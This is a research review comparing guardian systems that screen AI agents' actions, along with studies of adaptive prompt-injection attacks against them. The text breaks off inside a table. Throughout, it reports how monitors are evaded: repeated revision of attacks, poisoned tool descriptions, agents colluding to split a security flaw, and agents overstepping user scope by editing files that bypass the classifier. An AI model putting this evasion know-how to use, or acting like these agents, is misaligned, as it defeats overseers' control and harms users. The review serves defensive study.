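OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ship guardians that check an agent's actions, and all three have described how the guardians work. The companies disagree about whether a guardian should read the untrusted content the agent has read.

### OpenAI's guardrail for developers

OpenAI publishes a library of checks that developers can add to their agents. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that runs before and after each tool call. Before the call, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's goal. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes a bank transfer as well as a weather lookup, the check flags a problem. After the tool returns, the model checks whether the result fits the request, and flags a weather report that includes the user's bank balance.

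The judge receives the user's goal, the proposed calls or returned data, and by default up to ten recent turns of the conversation. Because it reads tool outputs directly, an attacker can plant text in them to try to persuade it. The developer sets how confident the judge must be to raise an alarm.

According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library by default rejects the offending call or result and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Developers can make it halt the run instead. If the check crashes, for instance because the configured model doesn't exist, the run continues as if the check had found nothing, unless developers have turned on a strict mode that raises an error. They probably should turn it on for a security check.

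OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,486 agent runs with misaligned behaviour and 97 harmless ones. About two thirds of the misaligned runs used AgentDojo's "important message" attack, and the rest were synthetic. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, caught at least 95% of the misaligned runs with a precision of 99.86%, or about two false alarms among the harmless runs. Precision was this high because 94% of the runs were misaligned. If only one run in a thousand contained an attack, precision would be about 4%.

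The default judge's detection rate at 1% false positives is zero, partly because the test is small. With 97 harmless runs, a single false alarm exceeds 1%, so only attacks that score above every harmless run count as detected. The judge probably gave two harmless runs the same top score as most of the attacks. GPT-5 caught 58.5% under this condition. In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the default judge's rate was 98.6%, measured on 1,000 synthetic runs.

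### Chrome's critic sees only the action

Gemini can carry out tasks on websites for users of the Chrome browser. One model reads the pages and plans each action, and a second, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. When the critic vetoes an action, it gives feedback to the planner, which can revise its plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

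Chrome also has a classifier that scans every page for injections while the planner works. It can stop actions based on a page it flags. Another component, shielded from web content, limits the agent to sites relevant to the task.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is supposed to stop before a purchase, payment or message and either get permission or let the user finish the step. User approval is the layer most likely to help with the invoice, because the critic can't confirm the supplier's account number.

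Google gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the critic. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) says the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" and suggests using the agent to collect and reconcile invoices from several billing sites, but gives no figures either. Google tests Chrome against automatically generated malicious sites and pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries.

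### Claude Code's approval classifier

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before running commands or changing files, and they accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs because they can contain injections, and the agent's own messages because the agent might use them to argue for a bad action.

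Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user allowed. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Hiding tool outputs from the classifier also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. The same problem would arise with an account number from an invoice.

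Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through two stages: a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flagged. A separate probe scans tool outputs on their way to the agent. It adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection, but removes nothing.

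| Test | Cases | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage dismisses nearly all the false alarms, but also some correct ones. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted insufficient evidence of consent. None of these tests measures prompt injection directly.

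After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. This makes false alarms tolerable, because the agent can keep working. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

Auto mode became the default on most plans in August 2026. A later release made it the default for new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

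### Codex's reviewer reads the tool outputs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and what it can reach on the network. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, a feature called Auto-review passes the request to a second agent. (In the source code, its policy sits in a folder named "guardian".)

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to gather missing facts, though it rarely does. Seeing tool outputs exposes the reviewer to planted text, a risk Anthropic avoids, but also lets it see where a value came from.

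When an action is denied, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% if the staff were always right. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed only 0.7% of synthetic injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8% when the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block. Red-teaming also found cases in which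 the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

### InfrastructureSentinel

Hewlett Packard Enterprise researchers designed a guardian for agents that manage data centres. Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, in *InfrastructureSentinel*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, have a guardian model enforce policies written in plain English. One example forbids anyone but a super-admin to remove more than five virtual machines in a single request. The guardian applies the policies at four control points:

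1. It reads the user's message before the agent does.
2. It checks the agent's planned tool calls and their parameters.
3. Just before a tool runs, it checks again that the action is still safe, since a database may have gone into backup since the plan was approved.
4. Afterwards it examines the result and writes an audit record.

The guardian also receives facts that an attacker's text can't easily change, such as the user's role, the time and the state of the system. Kumar and colleagues report that the guardian detected more than 85% of indirect injections, compared with 25% for a language model used as a simple filter, with false positives under 10%. It caught only "more than 50%" of violations of contextual policies, which plain-English rules are supposed to handle well. They give the guardian's results only as bounds, which makes them hard to assess.

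Kumar and colleagues tested InfrastructureSentinel, a prototype, on the company's internal high-performance computing systems, using scenarios from in-house experts. They report no production deployment.

Security vendors sell guardian agents too, which is a sign of adoption and not of effect.

### What outsiders have tested

The most favourable figure for any of these products comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

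However, attacks on the Claude models rarely succeeded even without the guardian. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The test is therefore strong evidence about the models but provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode works. It is better evidence about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, although OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published. The test also used fixed attack texts that Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older Claude model. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack by an outside researcher, Rehberger, that got through auto mode in at least three of every five runs, though the samples were very small.

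Apollo Research, another firm working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

Researchers without such a contract have mostly tested ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Almost half of these were file edits that never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file that listed the objects.

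Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions. Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's reviewer 93%, and the checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code 80%. These rates overstate the guardians' errors, because for 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the guardian could only have guessed it. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rules, approvals of the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code and 20–26% for the other two.

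Yang and colleagues also measured how much worse a guardian performs when it can't read tool outputs. They tested nine models with the same checking procedure and with the rules stated. Adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% overall, and from 60% to 4% for cancelled jobs, because a cancellation command often contains only the job's number, while the owner's name is in an earlier output. The checkers' inputs contained no injected text, so the experiment doesn't show how well hiding tool outputs protects a guardian from prompt injection.

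The three agents also ran 244 AgentDojo injection cases each. None proposed an out-of-scope action, so the guardians had no attacks to stop. The guardians still blocked about 12% of legitimate actions for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. Claude Code's rate is about 30 times the 0.4% Anthropic measured on its employees' coding work, so the lower rate may not hold for other kinds of tasks.

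Another weakness is that a command's text may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, shows the effects to a reviewer and undoes them if the reviewer refuses. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Auto mode was one of the six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a substitute classifier model, so its score doesn't describe the product. Caper can undo only local changes, so it can't reverse a payment.

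### How the designs compare

| System | Reads tool outputs | Facts from outside the conversation | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guardrail | Yes | None described | The developer chooses |
| Codex Auto-review | Yes | Read-only checks, rarely used | When the agent asks after a denial; the user can request a retry |
| Chrome's critic | No | None described | Before payments, messages and sensitive sites; after repeated vetoes |
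| Claude Code auto mode | No | Git status, repository visibility | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session |
| InfrastructureSentinel | Yes, after the action | User's role, time, system state | When a written policy requires it |

All five products perform detection. Verification is the least developed part, since most of the checking is a model judging what is already in the conversation. Claude Code's second stage reasons for longer than the first, but about the same input. The facts that Anthropic added after Apollo's tests are closer to real verification because they come from the repository itself.

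When a check in the coding agents or Chrome refuses an action, repair depends on the agent finding another one. None of the systems removes only the planted instruction from a tool output. OpenAI's guardrail rejects the whole output, and Claude Code's probe leaves the text in place and adds a warning.

Chrome asks the user when an action is important, while the coding agents mostly ask when the guardian has refused too often. If the guardian wrongly approved an invoice payment, only Chrome's design would still ask the user, who might not notice the wrong account number. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, testers caught about 5%. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people may do better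 in real use. But Claude Code's real users also approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People seem to pay more attention when the question is about the whole task, which is a reason to ask rarely.

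## Results against attackers who adapt

A test with fixed attack texts measures how often those texts work, but a real attacker can keep revising a text until it works. Fixed texts are also usually public, so the developers of a defence have often seen them, and recent models may resist them without help. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a test in which none of the original benchmark cases succeeded, even against the undefended agent, so those cases showed no differences between defences. With newly generated cases, the attack success rate (ASR) was 17.5% for the undefended agent, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 20% with MELON. These percentages suggest a sample of only about 40 cases, so small differences mean little.

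Nobody revised those new cases in response to each defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set the current standard for testing with attacks that adapt in this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What an adaptive test has to state

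Researchers call tests of very different strength "adaptive", so a reader needs to know at least four things about a test to interpret its result.

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because designs leak and many are published. The attacker may know the guardian's inputs and rules, its exact prompt, or even its model's weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to a text would help the attack.

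The number of attempts an attacker gets matters just as much, so a study should report the attack success rate at several attempt limits to show whether it levels off or keeps rising.

An attacker learns more from each failure if they can see the detector's score or the guardian's full explanation as well as the agent's final answer. Explanations like AgentVisor's, which help an agent correct a rejected call, would also help an attacker who could read them. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees almost nothing, but can practise beforehand on their own copy of the same product.

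Finally, a study should state whether it attacks the guardian, including its repair step, and the agent together, because a successful attack has to get past the guardian and still make the agent act. Testing the detector alone overstates the danger, since a text that fools it may no longer work on the agent. If the attack is optimised only against the agent, the test understates the danger because the attacker never tries to fool the guardian. A test that ends at the first alarm doesn't cover the repair step.

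The success rates for adaptive attacks given earlier come from tests that differ on these points, so they don't show which defence is strongest. The rates range from 6–8% for AgentWatcher to 15% for SIC, with AttriGuard and IntentGuard in between.

### A guardian for medical multi-agent systems

In a medical multi-agent system, several language models act as clinicians, discuss a case and reach a joint decision. Discussion doesn't reliably protect them from injection, because they all read the same planted text. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, found that a model that had followed an injection usually rejected the same text when asked to check it against the patient's findings. Their guardian makes this check after the system has given its answer:

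1. The **labeler**, a small model, marks each sentence of the record as an observation, such as a symptom or a test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
2. The **screener** looks for an interpretation that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. The **checker** judges each interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
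4. The software removes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again. Nothing checks the second answer.

In one example, the system correctly recommends a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV. When a planted note claims that experts recommend reassurance instead, the system changes its answer. The labeler marks the note as an interpretation, so it can't serve as evidence for itself. The checker then rejects the note because the patient's findings don't support it, and without the note the system recommends the drug again.

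In tests on exam questions with eight fixed attack texts, the guardian reduced the attack success rate from 22–61%, depending on the system, to 4–7%. With PromptArmor, the rate was 10–24%. When there was no attack, the guardian changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Sakib and colleagues then ran two harder tests on 100 cases. In the first, they used their knowledge of the defence to write three attacks, each aimed at one of its components. The attacker had one attempt and no feedback. In the second, a language model started from a published attack and could rewrite it up to five times, seeing the system's final answer after each attempt. The model was not told about the defence. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

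| Attack | Single model, no guardian | Single model, guardian | Multi-agent system, no guardian | Multi-agent system, guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the labeler | 21% | 5% | 19% | 3% |
| Aimed at the screener | 49% | 14% | 52% | 13% |
| Aimed at the checker | 32% | 6% | 38% | 7% |
| Revised, starting from an instruction | 84% | 35% | 77% | 31% |
| Revised, starting from an argument | 54% | 29% | 64% | 27% |

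Attacks designed around the defence succeeded 3–14% of the time, while attacks revised repeatedly succeeded 27–35% of the time. In this study, extra attempts with feedback helped the attacker more than knowing the defence's design. Part of the reason is that the attacks designed around the defence were also less effective against the undefended system, succeeding 19–52% of the time, compared with 54–84% for the revised attacks.

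The extra attempts alone could explain the higher rates. In the main experiment, the two starting texts succeeded against the guarded single model 9.1% and 6.3% of the time. Six independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once in

$$1 - (1 - 0.091)^6 \approx 44\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - (1 - 0.063)^6 \approx 32\%$$

of cases. The measured rates were 35% and 29%. The attacker may have learned little from the feedback and simply benefited from trying several different texts. A stronger attacker would know the defence and also revise, and Sakib and colleagues tested no such attacker, so 35% isn't an upper limit.

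Most failures happened at the checker. Where the undefended system had followed an injection, the labeler classified the planted text correctly 97% of the time, but the checker rejected it only 87% of the time. The checker also removes true statements it can't confirm. On the hardest questions, adding truthful context to the record raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the guardian, but only to 52% with it.

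The defence treats the patient's findings as correct, so it can't detect a planted laboratory value. This is the same problem as the false account number, and Sakib and colleagues likewise conclude that such values have to be checked at their source.

### BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of injections collected from real websites. It has 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections come from pages that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

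To test adaptive attacks, the team ran seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Each attack began with the original injection. If it failed, one language model examined the agent's run and another revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. Programs checked the agent's answer or changes in its simulated environment against success conditions the team had set in advance.

The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of tasks. The revised injections succeeded on between 30.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 95.4% (Kimi K2). Kimi K2 had looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the original injections, at 0.6% compared with 2.1%. Attacks that had to change something, rather than just influence the agent's answer, succeeded less often, at 7.9% against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5.

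These seven agents had no guardian. The team also repeated the test on one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a small detector called BrowseSafe-Guard that reads each page before the agent does. The detector replaces any page it flags with a notice that the page was blocked.

| | Original text | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts | Changes something, within 64 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
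| No guardian | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 82.1% | 97.9% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 66.7% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections and cut successful attacks by about two thirds. When attackers could make up to 64 attempts, it cut successful attacks by only a tenth. It also raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. That might discourage an attacker who pays for each attempt or risks being noticed, but probably not one who can practise in private.

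The guarded agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, so watching for unfinished tasks wouldn't reveal most of them.

### Pop-ups adapted to each defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-ups that resemble ordinary notices, such as requests to sign in again. The pop-ups' harmful destinations appear only in the page's code. An attack succeeds if the agent enters text on a false sign-in page, grants a permission or downloads a file before the guardian raises an alarm.

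The attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its model's weights. It gets up to ten attempts per page and sees the defence's explanation or response after each one. The team then tested the chosen page in three new runs.

The table gives attack success rates for five of the defences. Browser-use agents receive a list of the page's buttons and fields as well as a screenshot, while computer-use agents receive only the screenshot.

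| Defence | Type | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B | Detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Action guard | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| VPI-Bench prompt | Warning in the agent's prompt | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
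| In-Context Defense | Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. Most defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so adapting the attacks could make little difference. It made the most difference against SnapGuard, which had seemed by far the best defence. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a measure of how visually complex the screenshot was, and an attacker can change a page's appearance without changing the attack.

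The study's test is hard for the defences because a guardian that sees only a screenshot can't tell where a button leads. Several of these defences stop nearly all attacks when the pop-up states the harmful request openly. The protected agent was also a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which followed about nine in ten of the fixed attacks when undefended.

DeAction comes closest to a guardian loop because it compares each action with the user's task and gives the agent feedback so it can correct itself. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that correction, because they ended each run at the first block. They also used a different guard model from the original DeAction. In their tests, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, but only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

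The team also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack but flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups in the browser-use setting and 38.9% in the computer-use setting. The comparison uses the original detector's results on fixed pages, so the perfect score doesn't appear to include attacks revised to evade the retrained detector.

An attacker may not need access to the target agent. Pages developed against one agent worked without further revision on two others with the same defences, 84–95% of the time on average. Hiding the guardian's responses from outsiders therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can practise on a similar system.

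### Agent swarms as attackers

The attacking model's ability also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used eight teams of two agents that shared notes and their best attempts. Together they had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The injection defences that Google runs outside its models were switched off in the main experiments, so these test models rather than guardians.

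When Gemini 4 Argon powered the attackers, it was also the best defender. It resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 in 10% of scenarios, and the three open-weight models each did so in 1%.

Models resisted weaker attackers much better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash powered the attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts, and Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 70%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's figure fell to 31% when Gemini 4 Argon powered the attackers. A guardian that passes an adaptive test this year could therefore fail it next year if the attackers use a better model. Attackers also did better when they could read the target's written reasoning, which lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 61%. Guardians that write out their reasoning may have a similar weakness if attackers can read it.

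Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers harmless goals unrelated to the user's task, to test whether a model ignores outside instructions rather than whether it recognises harm. The results may therefore overstate how often these models would carry out an obviously harmful instruction. In a smaller comparison on AgentDojo, with Google's external defences left on, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases within 25 attempts. The comparison had no run with those defences off, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

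### The case for fixed rules outside the model

The guardians in these tests rely on trained models or statistical measures that a suitable text or image can mislead. Fixed rules don't have this weakness. For example, a rule that allows payments only to saved payees blocks payments to any other account, however an invoice is worded.

CaMeL applies this idea to the whole agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second reads untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and applies security policies before every tool call. FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, then enforces rules based on those labels. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and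 with what arguments.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested their own rule-based monitor with two small Qwen models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacked runs, but the monitor let attacks through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The monitor can keep an agent fairly safe even when the agent follows the attacker's instructions most of the time.

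Those attacks were fixed, however. On the same attacks, a detector combined with marking of untrusted text reduced the larger model's rate to 0%, so that model's results alone would favour the detector. The paper's adaptive comparison strongly favours the monitor, but it is a simulation that assumes detectors weaken with repeated attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model's results with the detector contradict this assumption.

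*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that most of the evidence for rule-based defences such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent comes from fixed benchmarks. Detectors also looked strong on fixed benchmarks before adaptive attacks defeated them. There are exceptions, such as the adaptive attacks that Progent's developers wrote, but no independent test applies the same strong attacks to all these systems.

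Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack against the least rigid part of Progent, a language model that writes the rules and can widen them after reading tool outputs. On part of AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% with the standard attack. The new attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team wrote only one attack text and didn't revise it after failures. The text may also have been less persuasive to the agent, as with the attacks aimed at the medical guardian. With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

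Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo attacks rarely got past Progent or DRIFT. Both systems consult a language model at every step, so neither relies purely on fixed rules. The team used different models for this role when developing the attacks and when measuring them, so they describe their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by practising on the exact system in use.

How well rules stop attacks also depends on how they are implemented. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 effective attack variants through four monitors. A list of permitted tools would have admitted 27 of them, simple checks on the tools' arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and a monitor that tied permissions to the specific task 1. Testing only attacks that don't vary their arguments wouldn't have shown the difference between the simple and careful checks.

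Rules that protect one kind of agent can lose all their benefit when adapted to another. *INFUSE* (2026) tested CaMeL-style and Progent rules on agents that write free-form shell commands instead of structured tool calls. Neither measurably improved security across five models. The finding applies only to those adaptations, but an operator can't assume that AgentDojo results will hold for a coding agent.

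Strict rules also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On the newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest ASR, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor. CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%.

Narisetty and colleagues' top priority for further testing is an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a model that obeyed every injection still got an unauthorised action past the strictest monitor in 23% of runs. The monitor stopped all the severe actions, and the ones that got through were misuses of permitted actions, such as writing a false report. But the study rated severity by tool and had no payment tool, so it didn't cover a payment to the wrong account, which would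 be a severe misuse of a permitted tool.

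## Faults that come from the loop itself

Some of a guardian's failures have little to do with the attacker's skill. A second check can repeat the first one's mistake, a false alarm can stop harmless work, and a guardian that learns from experience can learn the wrong lesson. Researchers have measured some of these faults in guardians, but the case for others rests on evidence from related systems or on argument alone.

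### When every check misses the same attack

Suppose a check misses 10% of attacks. If three such checks fail independently, only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all of them. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks fool all three, and that the checks are independent on the rest. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

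$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5.0\%$$

A tenth check would hardly lower this. Testing each check separately can't distinguish the two cases, so an operator has to run all the checks on the same attacks and count the attacks that every check misses.

Language models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The overlap was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, which is a reason to use a guardian from a different developer than the agent's. It was also higher between more accurate models, so upgrading both the agent and the guardian could reduce their errors but increase the share they have in common.

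A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and using the two kinds in sequence helped little. Some of these shared errors may come from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. The task was also grading against a rubric rather than finding injections.

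For injections, the evidence is mixed. Liu broke down the results on the BIPIA benchmark by type of attack, with every detector set to 1% false positives. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that change how an assistant answers the user's question, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the first type and 61% of the second. An operator who ran both would catch most attacks of either type, but could get up to twice as many false alarms. But almost every detector and judge missed most of the injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which had trained on examples from this benchmark, caught 93% of them, and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%. No other detector or judge caught more than 20%, so Sheltron and the Qwen judge together would still miss at least 60%.

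*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another test set, where the detectors' errors were "concentrated but not identical". It proposes choosing a detector for each input based on where each one tends to fail. This helps only with attacks that at least one detector can catch.

Giving the checks different questions or different information is better supported. When Ying and colleagues removed any one of AgentVisor's three audits, attacks got through that the other two didn't stop. Only different information, such as a record of last month's payment, can expose the false account number on the invoice. Two models that read the same number will agree about it, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction for a check to find.

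Whether two checks share a blind spot also matters less if the second one never runs. Many loops save time by sending only flagged or doubtful inputs to the slower check. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that detectors passed the attacks they missed with near-certainty, so rechecking borderline cases wouldn't have found them. The attacks that two production detectors missed worked 39–44% of the time, about as often as the ones they caught (37–46%). The two detectors had let through 53–68% of all the attacks that worked. An operator could at least estimate how many attacks the first check misses by running the slower check on a random sample of passed inputs.

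### Tool descriptions that the guardian trusts

A guardian can judge only what it receives, and many designs treat tool descriptions as trusted. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference) tested what happens when an attacker controls some of these descriptions. An agent's model reads the description of every available tool at every step, so a false statement in a minor tool's description can lead the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool, even if the minor one never runs. A guardian that scans only tool outputs will miss this attack because the false statement is in the description.

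The team altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones that agents rarely use, and tested five defences with GPT-4o as the agent. These included the simple tool filter, Progent and DRIFT. For Progent and DRIFT, the team also added text aimed at the model that writes the permissions. The attack success rate was relatively high with all five defences. The agents still completed most of the users' tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

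Lin and colleagues' VIGIL tries to clean the descriptions, though orders hidden in them still succeeded 16–23% of the time. Shi and colleagues' own system, Tool-Guard, leaves the descriptions as they are and works as follows:

1. **Check the purpose.** Before a call runs, a model decides whether it fits the user's request and the calls already approved.
2. **Check the arguments.** A model decides whether values such as recipients come from the request or from earlier tool outputs. Neither check reads the tool descriptions.
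3. **Separate the tools.** If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a second list. The agent then plans its next step twice, seeing only one list each time.
4. **Choose and check again.** Usually only one of the two plans contains a usable call. That call goes through both checks before it runs. Tool-Guard allows at most two new plans for the same call.

The tool that fails a check is often benign, and the description that misled the agent belongs to another tool. Moving the benign tool to its own list keeps it available while preventing that description from affecting how the agent uses it.

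With Tool-Guard, ASR averaged between 0.4% and 1.5% over five runs, depending on the model. In adaptive tests with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced ASR from 15.5% to 2.1% (two of 97 tasks) when the attack method PAIR kept revising the descriptions, and from 13.4% to zero against another method, TAP. In a separate test with GPT-4o, the two checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but benign utility was 55.7%, compared with 72.2% for the full system. The separate lists therefore help mainly by preserving the agent's usefulness.

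In these tests, Shi and colleagues used tools that behaved as intended. The second check accepts any value that appeared in an earlier tool output, so the false account number from the invoice would probably pass.

### How much history helps

A guardian may also receive too little of the earlier history. The September 2026 study of the testing framework *ORBIT* compares a monitor that judges each message or tool call alone with a guardian that also receives all of the same agent's earlier messages and tool calls. Both use the small model GPT-5 Nano to give each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and both block actions that score 0.5 or above.

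In the main comparison, several agents running on GPT-5.4 fix bugs in the same code repository. In one version, a compromised agent has secret orders to insert a security flaw. In another, two agents collude by each writing half of a flaw, so that neither half is dangerous alone. Each condition has 50 cases.

| Defence | ASR, compromised agent | ASR, colluding pair | False blocks in 50 harmless runs |
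|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 0 |
| Monitor, one action at a time | 12% | 30% | 27 |
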